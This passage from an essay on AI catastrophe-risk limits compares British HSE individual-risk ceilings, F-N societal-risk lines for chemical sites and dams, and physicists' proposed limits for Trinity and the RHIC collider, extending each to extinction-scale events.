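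The figures for the smaller catastrophe assume that everyone is equally likely to die. HSE applies its limits to the person at greatest risk, and a real catastrophe would probably put some people at much greater risk than others. An engineered disease, for example, would kill more people where hospitals are poor. If all 800 million victims came from a vulnerable group of 1.6 billion, each member would face a risk of *h*/2, and the British ceiling would limit *h* to 1 in 5,000 per year. If the victims were certain to be one particular tenth of humanity, the limit on *h* would be 1 in 10,000, the same as for extinction.

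HSE also set its ceiling for a single industrial plant, which makes sense for a chemical works because few people live near several. But any AI developer whose systems could cause a global catastrophe puts everyone on Earth at risk. If ten such companies each imposed the full risk of 1 in 10,000, everyone would face a total risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, the British limit for workers in the most dangerous trades. So the ceiling has to cover all the companies together, and someone has to divide it among them.

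### Why this is lenient

A cap on individual risk is the same whether people would die separately or all at once. If each of 8 billion people faced an independent 1-in-10,000 risk of death every year, about 800,000 would die each year, fewer than now die on the roads, and humanity would be practically certain to survive. A single event with a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone in a given year would put each person at the same risk, so both cases sit right at the British ceiling. But the second carries a 1-in-10,000 chance that humanity dies out that year.

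The result is odd when compared with HSE's own figures for nuclear accidents. In 1988 the agency concluded that a risk of one considerable accident in 10,000 years, from a whole programme of modern reactors, would be only just tolerable. Such an accident might eventually kill hundreds of people, perhaps a thousand. HSE later replaced the figure for the programme with a limit for each plant, partly because nobody knew how safe future designs would be. The individual ceiling allows extinction at the same rate, though extinction would kill at least 8 million times as many people.

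HSE recognised this weakness, writing that the risk to an individual is not an adequate measure of the total because the number of people at risk also matters. It said in 2001 that its individual limits "rarely bite", since hazards dangerous enough to reach them usually provoke wider public concern first, and that concern often decides whether the risk is accepted. HSE also allows that some outcomes may be so bad that society would refuse them at any probability. Extinction must be a candidate, but an individual limit would not treat it differently from other hazards.

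The Americans came closer to counting large accidents more heavily. The advisory committee's first proposal, in 1980, included a separate limit on deaths across society and gave slightly more weight to an accident that killed many people at once. Neither number in the final policy gives large accidents extra weight. In 1985 the committee pointed out that the cancer goal was a goal for individual risk, because it didn't depend on how many people were affected. The 1986 policy kept it as one of the two measures anyway.

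The method is also lenient about time, because it limits the risk in each year but not the total over many years. HSE noted that the nuclear industry had always aimed to protect people in the foreseeable future at least as well as people today, and it rejected discounting future deaths from radiation. A constant ceiling fits this approach, since it gives someone born in the year 5000 the same protection as someone born now. It is therefore the only limit considered so far that can stay the same forever without awkwardness. But a regime could meet the British ceiling every year and still have a 63% chance of ending in extinction within ten thousand years. The calculation also leaves out the people who would then never be born, because it counts only people who are killed.

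### Rights and fairness

Defenders of an individual limit justify it on grounds of fairness and don't usually claim that it captures everything bad about a disaster. HSE's "equity-based" criterion starts from the premise that every person has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. If regulators only compared total costs with total benefits, they could let a plant put a few neighbours in great danger because millions of customers got cheap electricity. An individual limit prevents this. HSE uses the equity criterion at the top of its framework and relies mainly on weighing costs and benefits below that.

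The ceiling on each person's risk protects small groups from bearing danger on behalf of everyone else, a problem that a world catastrophe may hardly raise. If AI threatened everyone about equally, there would be no such group to protect, and the ceiling would have little effect. This is a large part of why the method permits so much risk. An AI regime is more likely to be unfair in who gets the benefits.

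In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a theory that covers both risks and benefits. He starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by other people. Taken strictly, this right would forbid driving, since every driver puts pedestrians in some danger. Hansson therefore allows exposure when it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Road traffic can qualify, at least roughly, because people accept danger from other drivers in return for being able to drive, and everyone gets food and ambulances by road. A factory that poisons a village to enrich shareholders elsewhere does not qualify, even if the total gains exceed the harm.

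A worldwide AI regime could meet part of Hansson's test. Averaged over a lifetime, a person's chance of dying is about 1 in 100 a year, so if AI-driven medicine cut everyone's death rate by 1%, each person's risk would fall by 1 in 10,000 a year. For each person's own survival, that would offset an extinction risk at the British ceiling. People who never get the medicine would have no such compensation. The test would then require the people running the regime to spread the benefits much more widely than markets normally do, or to lower the risk until it was trivial even for those who gained nothing.

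*Contractualists* reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Objections to a principle are compared one person at a time, so many small objections do not add up to a big one. Contractualists disagree about how to apply this to risk. Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) considers each person's prospects before the outcome is known. On that view, a person's objection to a 1-in-10,000 chance of death is fairly weak, and it gets no stronger because everybody else would die too. This yields roughly the same individual limit as the regulators use, and it is just as lenient.

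The alternative is to judge a policy by its outcome and the objections its victims could make. A tiny risk spread over enough people will almost certainly kill somebody, and that person could always object that the policy killed them. Applied consistently, this standard would forbid air travel and probably some vaccines, so most people who take risk seriously will find it too strict.

Contractualists can make a better objection to extinction, which is that a person loses more by dying along with everyone else than by dying alone. Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), imagines people who know that they will live out their natural lives but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He thinks many things they care about would lose their point. If he is right, each individual loses more in an extinction than the *f* × *h* formula counts, and has a stronger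 complaint against a 1-in-10,000 risk of it than against the same risk of dying in a car crash. It isn't clear how much stronger. A parent might well think dying in an extinction ten times worse, which would lower the ceiling to 1 in 100,000, but a regulator would struggle to defend any particular number.

### Consent

Consent is harder to get than a fair share of the benefits. A worker can in principle leave a dangerous job and a family can move away from a reactor, though both may be difficult, but nobody can move away from a global catastrophe. HSE accepted that people do not bear major industrial risks of their own free will, and wanted decisions about them made "by public discussion and through our representative institutions". It did not require everyone to agree, and by its definition society as a whole can tolerate a risk that some of its members would refuse.

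No parliament represents everyone exposed to a worldwide risk. Requiring unanimous consent would not work either, because a single person could then veto any policy, even a ban on advanced AI, since a ban might deprive sick people of treatments. The most that seems feasible is for governments to agree on a limit that later governments are free to tighten. That would give people some control over a limit with no end date, but it could not justify accepting the risk permanently on behalf of people not yet born.

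Nuclear regulators have already faced a small version of this problem. Some French reactors could in principle have an accident that affects southern Britain, and British voters have no say over them. HSE wrote that the risk from these reactors, and from the older British ones, "exists and is accepted", subject to its continuing reviews of certain older plants. But it is unclear in what sense the people of Kent had accepted the risk from the French reactors.

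The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff spent years attacking this kind of inference. Its best-known advocate, the engineer Chauncey Starr, argued in 1969 that accident statistics reveal how much risk society finds acceptable. He concluded that people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they choose them than when others impose them. Fischhoff and his colleagues objected that people often don't know the risks they run or have no alternative, so the statistics may record only what people have been forced to bear. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), they asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies. The members generally thought the current risks were unacceptably high.

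This objection weakens the British ceiling more than the American goals. HSE based its limit for workers on the risks that miners and offshore crews ran, many of whom may have had few other ways to earn a living, and then divided that limit by ten to get the ceiling. The NRC used the ordinary risk of accidents as a yardstick for what counts as small and allowed a thousandth of it, which doesn't depend on anyone having consented to the ordinary risk. The American figure, which allows extinction at most once in 2 million years, is therefore a better starting point for an individual limit for AI.

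However, *Acceptable Risk* (1981), by Fischhoff and his co-authors, argues that no level of risk is acceptable in general, because people choose between options, each with its own risks, costs and benefits. By that reasoning, a 1-in-2-million yearly chance of extinction would be indefensible if a slightly slower and equally useful way of developing AI carried a chance of 1 in 200 million.

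## Limits that tighten as the death toll rises: chemical sites and dams

A limit on each person's risk doesn't reflect how many people could die together, which matters for chemical sites as well as for extinction. The 1992 edition of HSE's nuclear guidance gives the example of a supermarket near a hazardous plant. Each shopper spends so little time there that the plant adds almost nothing to their yearly risk of death, but the shop is full of people, so a major accident would be a disaster. Engineers therefore also limit societal risk, usually with an F-N line, which requires accidents to be rarer the more people they would kill.

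### Anchor, slope and floor

Suppose a chemical plant could have three kinds of accident, killing 5, 50 or 500 people, with yearly probabilities of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 200,000. An engineer adds up the probabilities, starting from the worst accident. The yearly chance of an accident that kills at least 500 people is 1 in 200,000. The chance of one that kills at least 50 is 1 in 20,000 plus 1 in 200,000, or about 1 in 18,000, and the chance of one that kills at least 5 is about 1 in 950. The plant's F-N curve plots these frequencies against the number of deaths, on scales where each step multiplies by ten. The regulator draws a limit on the same chart, and the plant passes if its curve stays under the limit everywhere.

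To draw the limit, the regulator picks an *anchor*, which is one accident size and the highest frequency it will tolerate for it, and then a *slope*. If the anchor is a frequency F₀ for accidents killing N₀ or more, the line is

F(N) = F₀ × (N₀ / N)^a

where −*a* is the slope on the chart. With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, so frequency multiplied by deaths is the same all along the line. With a slope of −2, it must be a hundred times rarer, which is risk aversion. Some regulators also set a *floor*, a frequency at which the line stops falling and runs flat however many people could die.

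### Canvey Island

The best-known British benchmark comes from Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where oil and gas installations stood close to a large population. In 1976, after a public inquiry into whether to revoke planning permission on the island, ministers asked for a study of the dangers there. The government published the results two years later (Hansard, 1978). The study led to safety improvements that, by HSE's calculation, cut the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

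A government committee on the transport of dangerous substances later read the Canvey decision as a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year on accidents killing 500 people. It extended the limit to other death tolls along a line with a slope of −1, which gives no extra weight to large accidents. It also drew a second line a thousand times lower and called risks below it negligible. In 2001 HSE kept the frequency but cut the death toll to 50, which made the limit ten times stricter. HSE's limit covers a single major industrial activity and was meant particularly for cases where people have some choice about accepting the hazard. In 1992 HSE had written that society might reasonably demand a lower risk in such cases.

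So the anchor came from a political decision about one island, not from a principle. HSE has also applied it loosely. O'Donnell (2009), in *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment*, reports that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded it. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since-withdrawn guidance for inspectors of those sites, describes a policy of not enforcing improvements when societal risk was the only concern. Operators were expected to make cheap improvements voluntarily but could leave bigger ones until old plant wore out.

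### The Dutch line

The Netherlands chose a steeper slope. For chemical-site accidents that kill *N* or more people, where *N* is at least 10, Dutch policy compares the yearly frequency at each site with 0.001 divided by *N*². That gives 1 in 100,000 a year for 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 and 1 in a billion for 1,000. One accident that kills 100 people therefore counts as much as 100 accidents that kill 10 each.

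The Dutch group-risk line was only an "orientation value", which a local authority could exceed if it gave its reasons. Planners did have to follow the limit on individual risk near homes, 1 in a million a year. The planning law that took effect in 2024 relies more on mapped areas around hazardous sites, where authorities have to consider how to protect people.

### Dams

The US Bureau of Reclamation is responsible for 360 of the more hazardous dams and dikes in the western states. Its safety programme grew out of the failure of Teton Dam in Idaho in 1976. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) restate its limits as a single line with three parts:

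- For a dam whose failure would kill up to 10 people, the yearly chance of failure should be below 1 in 10,000.
- Between 10 and 1,000 deaths, the chance of failure multiplied by the number of deaths should stay below 0.001 a year. A dam that could kill 100 people should therefore fail less than once in 100,000 years.
- From 1,000 deaths upwards, the line is flat at 1 in a million.

The agency defends the starting point by comparing it with the average American's chance of dying in a given year, which is about 0.009, or 90 times higher. It considers the exact slope less important than the general idea that dams whose failure could kill many people should meet a higher standard.

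The Bureau of Reclamation also says it takes no position on how much risk society should accept. Its *Public Protection Guidelines Rationale* explains that officials avoided a title like "tolerable risk criteria" because they wanted to focus on managing risk. Engineers use the numbers to decide which dams to fix first. A dam with risk slightly above the guideline may stay as it is if the engineers can make a good case, and a dam below it may still need work.

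### Extending the lines to eight billion deaths

The British line and the sloping part of the dam guideline both hold frequency multiplied by deaths constant. For the British line the constant is 50 × 1/5,000, or 0.01. For dams it is 0.001. To extend each line to extinction, divide the constant by 8 billion:

British: 0.01 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1.25 × 10⁻¹², or 1 in 800 billion a year

Dams: 0.001 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1.25 × 10⁻¹³, or 1 in 8 trillion a year

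The Dutch line divides by the square of the death toll, which is 6.4 × 10¹⁹:

Dutch: 0.001 ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻²³, or 1 in 6.4 × 10²² a year

Rounded to the nearest power of ten, these are 1 in 10¹², 1 in 10¹³ and 1 in 10²³. For 800 million deaths, the limit is ten times as high on the lines with a slope of −1 and a hundred times as high on the Dutch line.

| Limit | Allowed *h*, extinction | Allowed *h*, 800 million deaths |
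|---|---|---|
| British anchor, slope −1 | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 80 billion |
| US dam guideline, sloping part extended | 1 in 8 trillion | 1 in 800 billion |
| Dutch line, slope −2 | 1 in 6.4 × 10²² | 1 in 6.4 × 10²⁰ |
| US dam guideline with its floor | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Australian floor for existing dams | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Because *F* includes all accidents killing *N* or more people, the limit for 800 million deaths also covers extinction. Under the British line, the combined probability of all catastrophes of that size or larger could be at most 1 in 80 billion a year.

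These are limits on what is tolerable, but a regime that accepts a risk permanently needs something closer to the level at which regulators stop asking for further reductions. The transport committee's "negligible" line is 0.0001 divided by *N*. HSE's withdrawn guidance for chemical sites set its "broadly acceptable" boundary a hundred times below the stricter 2001 limit, which gives the same line. For extinction, that line is 1 in 80 trillion a year.

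Any of these extended lines would, in practice, solve the problem of risk accumulating over time. At 1 in 800 billion a year, the total risk over a billion years is about an eighth of one percent. That limit is 80 million times stricter than the British ceiling on individual risk.

The extended figures are very sensitive to the slope. At 10 deaths, the British line allows 1 in 1,000 a year and the Dutch line 1 in 100,000, a hundredfold gap that two sensible governments might easily end up with. At 8 billion deaths, the Dutch limit is 80 billion times stricter. Even changing the slope from −1 to −1.2 while keeping the British anchor would make the limit for extinction about 44 times stricter. The anchor matters much less. Using the transport committee's 500 deaths in place of HSE's 50 changes the limit by a factor of ten.

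### What a floor would permit

Dam engineers do not extend their lines this far. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Governance and Guidelines* (2019), a chapter of a manual it shares with the US Army Corps of Engineers, describes a floor that the Australian National Committee on Large Dams introduced. In 1994 the committee drew a line at a yearly probability of 0.001 divided by the number of deaths, with a floor of 1 in a million. In 2003 it raised the floor for existing dams to 1 in 100,000, so the limit stops tightening at 100 deaths. For new dams and major enlargements, both the line and the floor are ten times lower.

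The Australian committee admitted that its floor was "without precedent". It chose the lowest risk that it thought anyone could realistically assure, given the state of dam technology and risk estimation. Many old dams used very poor technology, and owners could not bring them up to modern standards. The committee thought the only alternative to accepting the floor was to abandon the dams, which it considered too useful to lose.

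Reclamation's reasons have more to do with money. It expects further spending on a dam to achieve little once the chance of failure is below 1 in a million a year, and without a floor, very safe dams would compete for funds with dams much more likely to fail. Dams that survive their first five years have historically failed at a rate of about 1 in 12,500 a year, so the floor is already 80 times lower than the historical rate.

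The Army Corps of Engineers individually reviews dams in the same region of the chart, where a failure could kill 1,000 people or more and has an estimated probability below 1 in a million a year. USACE (2019), a Corps bulletin on levees, calls for close scrutiny of such cases because probabilities that low are hard to estimate with the available methods. FERC uses the same boundary. It closely examines how far it can trust the estimate, expects full compliance with its essential engineering guidelines, and then weighs the project's risks against its benefits. Dams in that region therefore don't get the automatic permission to operate that a true floor would give them.

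For a world catastrophe, a floor undoes nearly all of the tightening that the slope achieves. At the American floor of 1 in a million a year, the risk of extinction would amount to 8,000 expected deaths a year, eight million times the 0.001 that Reclamation allows on the sloping part of its line. At the Australian floor for existing dams, it would amount to 80,000. Over ten thousand years, the total risk of extinction would be about 1% at the American floor and nearly 10% at the Australian one. A floor also sets the same limit for both reference events, so this approach would give a regime no more reason to prevent extinction than to prevent a catastrophe that killed one person in ten.

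The engineers' reasons for a floor do not transfer well to AI. A floor for dams can do only limited harm because geography caps the death toll, and no dam could kill billions. The Australian committee's choice was between accepting the floor and abandoning the dam. People disagree about the equivalent choice for AI, and those who would halt development until a good outcome is assured would choose to abandon it. The difficulty of estimating tiny probabilities is a better reason for a floor, and it applies more strongly to AI than to dams. But it shows only how low a risk engineers can verify, and people might still need the true risk to be much lower.

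American engineers also considered setting a death toll above which a dam would be unacceptable, however unlikely its failure. This limit would be a vertical line on an F-N chart. They rejected it because it might force them to close dams with extremely valuable benefits. Anyone who thinks extinction is unacceptable at any probability is in effect proposing a vertical line at 8 billion deaths, and would have to give up whatever benefits came with the risk.

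### Whether the lines stretch that far

HSE limited its anchor to major industrial installations. It warned that the figures might not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, even though these are events of roughly the same size as the accidents it had in mind. Extending the anchor from 50 deaths to 8 billion multiplies the death toll by 160 million.

The lines also have few past disasters behind them at very high death tolls. HSE's 1992 guidance put the worldwide rate of chemical accidents killing 100 or more people at about one every four years, so analysts can check their models against real events of that size. Reclamation estimates deaths from dam failures with curves fitted to about 60 historical cases over a century. None of those cases involved the rapid flooding of a very large city, so Reclamation sometimes uses simulations for that. If the evidence for dams is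 this limited for a city, it can't settle how frequency should trade off against deaths for the whole world.

After a local accident, the rest of society sends fire crews and doctors. Engineers set stricter limits on large accidents mostly because of how it reacts. HSE's 1995 definition of societal risk depended on whether an event would provoke a social or political response. O'Donnell reports a literature review that found little evidence that the public objects to multiple deaths as such. People react more strongly to accidents that they dread, can blame on a company or the government, or see as signs of dangers to come.

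None of these reactions could follow extinction, so they don't support a steep slope at 8 billion deaths. The case for one would have to rest on the loss of all later generations, which local accidents don't cause. The catastrophe that kills 800 million is more like a dam failure because survivors could still react, though outside help would be scarce if every country were in trouble at once.

O'Donnell's findings favour a slope of −1 over the Dutch −2. Reclamation's 2019 chapter defends sloping lines by noting that more than 100 people may die on American roads in a day without making the news, while a plane crash that killed as many would be a national story. But that contrast reflects public attention more than a considered preference. It is also an argument for a steeper slope than the −1 in Reclamation's own guideline, because a slope of −1 gives a death in a large accident the same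 weight as a death in a small one.

A slope of −1 is still hard to relax, because a gentler slope would mean that a death matters less when more people die alongside the victim, and few people would defend that. Someone who finds 1 in 800 billion absurdly strict has a better case against the constant. The 0.01 and 0.001 are allowances for one site or one dam, while an AI regime might benefit the whole world. Suppose a dam at Reclamation's guideline supplies a million people with water. That is one billionth of an expected death a year for each person who benefits. The same rate for 8 billion people allows eight expected deaths a year, or an extinction risk of 1 in a billion, which is 8,000 times looser than the extended dam line and still a thousand times stricter than the floor. The million customers are an assumption, but the calculation shows how much of the strictness comes from giving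 a worldwide technology the allowance of a single facility.

HSE values F-N charts partly because they let people compare industrial accidents with the natural disasters that society has to live with. Hellman's figure for an extinction-level asteroid strike, 1 in 100 million a year, is 8,000 times higher than the extended British limit. Critics could reasonably ask why AI should be thousands of times safer than asteroids. HSE would probably answer that people have no choice about asteroids, and that it expects a lower risk from hazards they can refuse.

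Like every limit based on deaths, an F-N line does not count a permanent loss of human control in which nobody dies. HSE recognised that deaths stood in for wider harm. In 1992 it said that it would ideally use a full table of harmful outcomes with the probability of each, and that a single total should supplement the table, not replace it.

In February 2017 the spillway at Oroville Dam in California began to fail. The dam held, but more than 180,000 people had to evacuate, and reconstruction cost over $1 billion. The accident probably would not have registered on American dam engineers' charts, which plot probability against deaths. They learned from it, and the Bureau of Reclamation now also looks for "incidents" of this kind, which are unlikely to kill anyone directly. It compares them on a grid of probability against economic cost and has set no numerical limit for them. An AI regime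 could screen for gradual loss of control in a similar way, but somebody would first have to say how bad such a loss would be, and economic cost would not measure that.

### Inconsistent choices

Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander raised a more basic objection in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (1997). They argued that F-N limits lead to inconsistent decisions, because a facility fails if its curve crosses the line at any point, regardless of the rest of the curve.

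Suppose two plants are judged by the British line. Plant A can have only one accident, which would kill 100 people and has a probability of 1 in 9,000 a year. The line allows at most 1 in 10,000 for 100 or more deaths, so plant A fails. Plant B can have accidents that kill 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 people, with yearly probabilities of 9 in 1,000, 9 in 10,000, 9 in 100,000 and 1 in 100,000. Its curve touches the line at each of these sizes but never crosses it, so plant B passes. Yet plant B causes more than three times as many expected deaths, 0.037 a year against 0.011, and could kill 1,000 people at once.

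Two options can also each be over the line while a gamble between them is under it. Suppose plant C has a 1 in 600 chance each year of an accident that kills 10 people, and plant D has a 1 in 6,000 chance of one that kills 100. Both are over the line. If an inspector thinks a site is equally likely to be C or D, its combined yearly chance of an accident killing 10 or more is about 1 in 1,090, and its chance of one killing 100 or more is 1 in 12,000. Both figures are under the line, so she approves the site, even though she would reject it if she learned which plant it was. AI regulators could easily be in her position, unsure whether the main danger is an engineered disease that kills hundreds of millions or a loss of control that kills everyone.

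Evans and Verlander preferred to score how bad each outcome is, multiply each score by the outcome's probability and add the results. If the score is the number of deaths, the total is expected deaths. A decision-maker who thinks large accidents are disproportionately bad can use a score that rises faster than the death toll. Either way, plant A comes out better than plant B, and a gamble between two bad options can't be better than both. HSE later moved in this direction. In guidance it has since withdrawn, it told inspectors to rely on expected deaths because research had cast doubt on mathematical weightings for large accidents.

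Some defend F-N lines, partly on practical grounds. O'Donnell's comparison of societal risk measures lists no significant disadvantages for F-N curves. It mentions the objection that they are "not a disutility function", but notes that another researcher, I. L. Hirst, had considered it. Unlike a single total, a curve also shows whether a site's expected deaths come from frequent small accidents or rare large ones, which call for different precautions. HSE thought the method had drawbacks but had proved helpful "in the absence of much else". HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes its view that judgements about how much to spend on safety should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go", which expected deaths alone would hide. If inspectors treat the line as a prompt for closer study, as FERC and Reclamation insist, a paradox like plant B's need not determine any decision.

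That defence is weaker for a permanent limit on AI risk. Such a limit would have to work as a rule, because companies and governments would have strong reasons to argue for exceptions. But the inconsistencies arise only when one line is applied to accidents of several sizes at once. For a single event of a fixed size, a slope of −1 is the same as a cap on expected deaths. The inconsistencies therefore don't affect the figure of 1 in 800 billion for extinction, and anyone who rejects that figure has to dispute the cap of 0.01 expected deaths a year behind it.

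## Limits proposed for experiments that might destroy the Earth

Unlike the engineers who set limits for chemical sites and dams, a few physicists considered the end of the world, because some theory, however far-fetched, suggested that an experiment they were planning could cause it. Hardly any of them gave a figure for the acceptable risk, and the figures they gave differ enormously.

### Compton's three in a million

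In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility with colleagues at Berkeley that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing energy that could spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the worry to Arthur Compton, his superior in the bomb project. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in a Sunday newspaper supplement. By her account, he had decided to stop the project if the chance of global catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

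No known calculation produced Compton's figure. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin calculated that a fireball would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it, but they gave no probability. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, said that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" because it was impossible. He told the physicist Adrian Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". In an interview in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said that Compton had never seen the calculations and so kept worrying.

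Compton may not have given this figure. Bethe thought Buck had misunderstood him, and Philip Ball, in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, wonders how much of the interview took place, since many of its quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Kent thinks the figure was probably Compton's, since he could easily have corrected Buck and had every reason to if she had wrongly portrayed him as gambling with humanity.

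If Compton did mean it, the limit was less reckless than it sounds. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a chance of three in a million came to about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the war killed on an average day. Compton feared that Germany would build the bomb first, but Germany surrendered two months before the first test. A risk that people accept once, in an emergency, is also a poor precedent for one they accept every year. At three in a million a year, the risk of catastrophe over ten thousand years would be about 3%. The physicist Max Tegmark has nevertheless brought Compton's name into the AI debate with the term "Compton constant".

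### Kent's limits for a particle collider

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory, began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. Some people feared that it would create a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter made partly of strange quarks. A negatively charged strangelet that lasted long enough would attract ordinary nuclei, absorb them and grow until it consumed the planet. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think this wouldn't happen, but some wanted evidence that depended less on theory.

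Cosmic rays have been colliding in space for billions of years. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, reasoned that if such collisions made dangerous strangelets, some would end up inside new stars and blow them up. Astronomers see only about five exploding stars per thousand years in a typical galaxy. From this, the three physicists calculated that RHIC had at most a 1 in 500 million chance of destroying the Earth in each year of operation, or 1 in 50 million over its planned ten years. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, pointed out ways such bounds could fail.

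Kent then asked whether the bound would be good enough even if it were sound. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he wrote that nobody seemed ever to have seriously examined how improbable a catastrophe must be to justify an experiment. He began by multiplying the bound by the number of people then alive:

0.00000002 × 6 billion = 120 expected deaths

With today's 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 160. Kent argued that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) would never have received permission if everyone had known that it would kill exactly 120 members of the public. He guessed that most people would put the acceptable number below about ten.

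Kent relied on two principles to extend his argument from a certain loss of 120 lives to a tiny chance of losing everyone. The first is that a community should regard a gamble as at least as bad as its average outcome, which is why people buy insurance even though insurers profit on average. The second is that the loss of *N* lives should count as at least *N* times as bad as the loss of one. Neither principle requires people to be especially averse to large accidents, so O'Donnell's finding that the public has little aversion to multiple deaths in themselves does not undermine the argument. A contractualist like Frick could still object that each person's chance of dying would be 2 in 100 million, and that nobody has much of a complaint about a risk that small. Kent himself compares it to an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack.

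Kent argues that a risk is negligible only if the expected number of deaths is much less than one. With 8 billion people alive, the total probability of destroying the Earth would have to be far below 1 in 8 billion. For an experiment lasting ten years, that is far below 1 in 80 billion a year.

#### The comparison with radioactive waste

Kent got a much stricter limit by looking at what Britain already required for the disposal of solid radioactive waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted the yearly risk to the most exposed people kept below 1 in 100,000, with further reductions until it was below 1 in a million. Those groups usually numbered between a few people and a few hundred. Kent judged that the accidents in question would typically kill fewer than ten, and took five as representative. The rest is division:

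0.000001 × 5 = 0.000005 expected deaths a year

0.000005 ÷ 6 billion ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁶, or roughly 1 in 10¹⁵ a year

For 8 billion people, the result is 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁶ a year, or 1 in 1.6 quadrillion. Kent wanted the actual risk to be far below this, because he thought a death in a world catastrophe should count at least as much as a death at a waste site.

He then added the people who would never be born. He assumed that humanity could last as long as the Earth remains habitable, about a billion years, with a steady population of roughly 10 billion and lives of 100 years:

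10 billion people × 1 billion years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁷ lives

That is ten million times the present population, so the limit becomes ten million times stricter, about 1 in 10²² a year. A steady population of 8 billion gives a limit of 1 in 1.6 × 10²² a year. Kent called tightening the limit this way controversial. It is unclear whether the loss would fall on the people who never exist or on those of us deprived of successors. He suggested that anyone unsure about it ask whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone. Those who answer no will not accept the extra factor of ten million.

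| Basis of the limit | Allowed *h*, extinction | Allowed *h*, 800 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| One expected death in ten years | 1 in 80 billion | 1 in 8 billion |
| British waste policy, people now alive | 1 in 1.6 quadrillion | 1 in 160 trillion |
| British waste policy, including future lives | 1 in 1.6 × 10²² | 1 in 160 trillion |

In the last row, the figure for 800 million deaths does not change, on the assumption that the survivors rebuild the population and later generations live much as they would have. Extinction then has to be 100 million times rarer than the smaller catastrophe, compared with ten times rarer when Kent counted only people alive now.

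Kent's figure for people now alive is 2,000 times stricter than the extended British F-N line, which allows 0.01 expected deaths a year where he allows 0.000005. Most of that gap comes from the rule he started with, but some comes from his choice of five deaths. The Board's limit applied to the risk borne by each person in the exposed group, whether the group had five members or three hundred. With three hundred deaths instead of five, the limit for extinction becomes about 1 in 27 trillion a year, which is 60 times looser. Taken literally, as a limit on individual risk, the Board's rule would allow a 1 in a million chance of extinction each year. Kent was right that accepting that figure for the whole world would be inconsistent with caring how many people die. But the waste policy doesn't settle how many deaths it was worth preventing, because the Board never had to decide that.

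### What the physicists replied

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, set up a panel to examine the danger from its planned collider. The panel's leader, Álvaro de Rújula, was one of the three who calculated the bound from exploding stars. According to Kent, de Rújula told New Scientist that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

Kent calculated the 120 deaths from a bound, which is the highest risk that the evidence fails to rule out. He agreed that the true risk might well be exactly zero, so the objection would be fair if he had meant the figure as a forecast. But the physicists had presented the bound as reassurance in its own right. Kent argued that to judge whether the bound was reassuring, one has to ask whether it would be right to go ahead if the risk were as high as the bound allows. He did the multiplication to answer that question.

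The physicists also misjudged how risk adds up over time. Dar and colleagues wrote that their bound made it "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years", but if the risk were at the bound, the chance of destroying the Earth over that period would be about 63%. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, whom Brookhaven's director had asked for a report, at first described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but removed the phrase after Kent objected. Their revised version, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, declines to say what probability would be acceptable and relies on physical arguments that, in their view, exclude the danger. Kent thought this approach might be defensible, but he understood that the government had approved the experiment partly because of the first version.

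Other critics objected that Kent had considered the risk but not the benefits. He agreed that collider physics might lead to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and that the chance of this need not be small compared with 1 in 10¹⁵, but said it might equally lead to unforeseen harm. He thought the objection didn't affect the argument about 120 deaths, because people who say they would refuse to let RHIC kill 120 members of the public have already taken its benefits into account. He added that benefits can justify a risk but can't make it negligible, and the collider's defenders had claimed that it was negligible.

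Kent responded to the complaint that his limits were utopian and would halt progress by saying that nobody had yet tried to meet them. More theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments could almost certainly have lowered the bounds for RHIC. He wanted people to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed a risky experiment, and experts with no stake in the experiment to check whether it met those limits.

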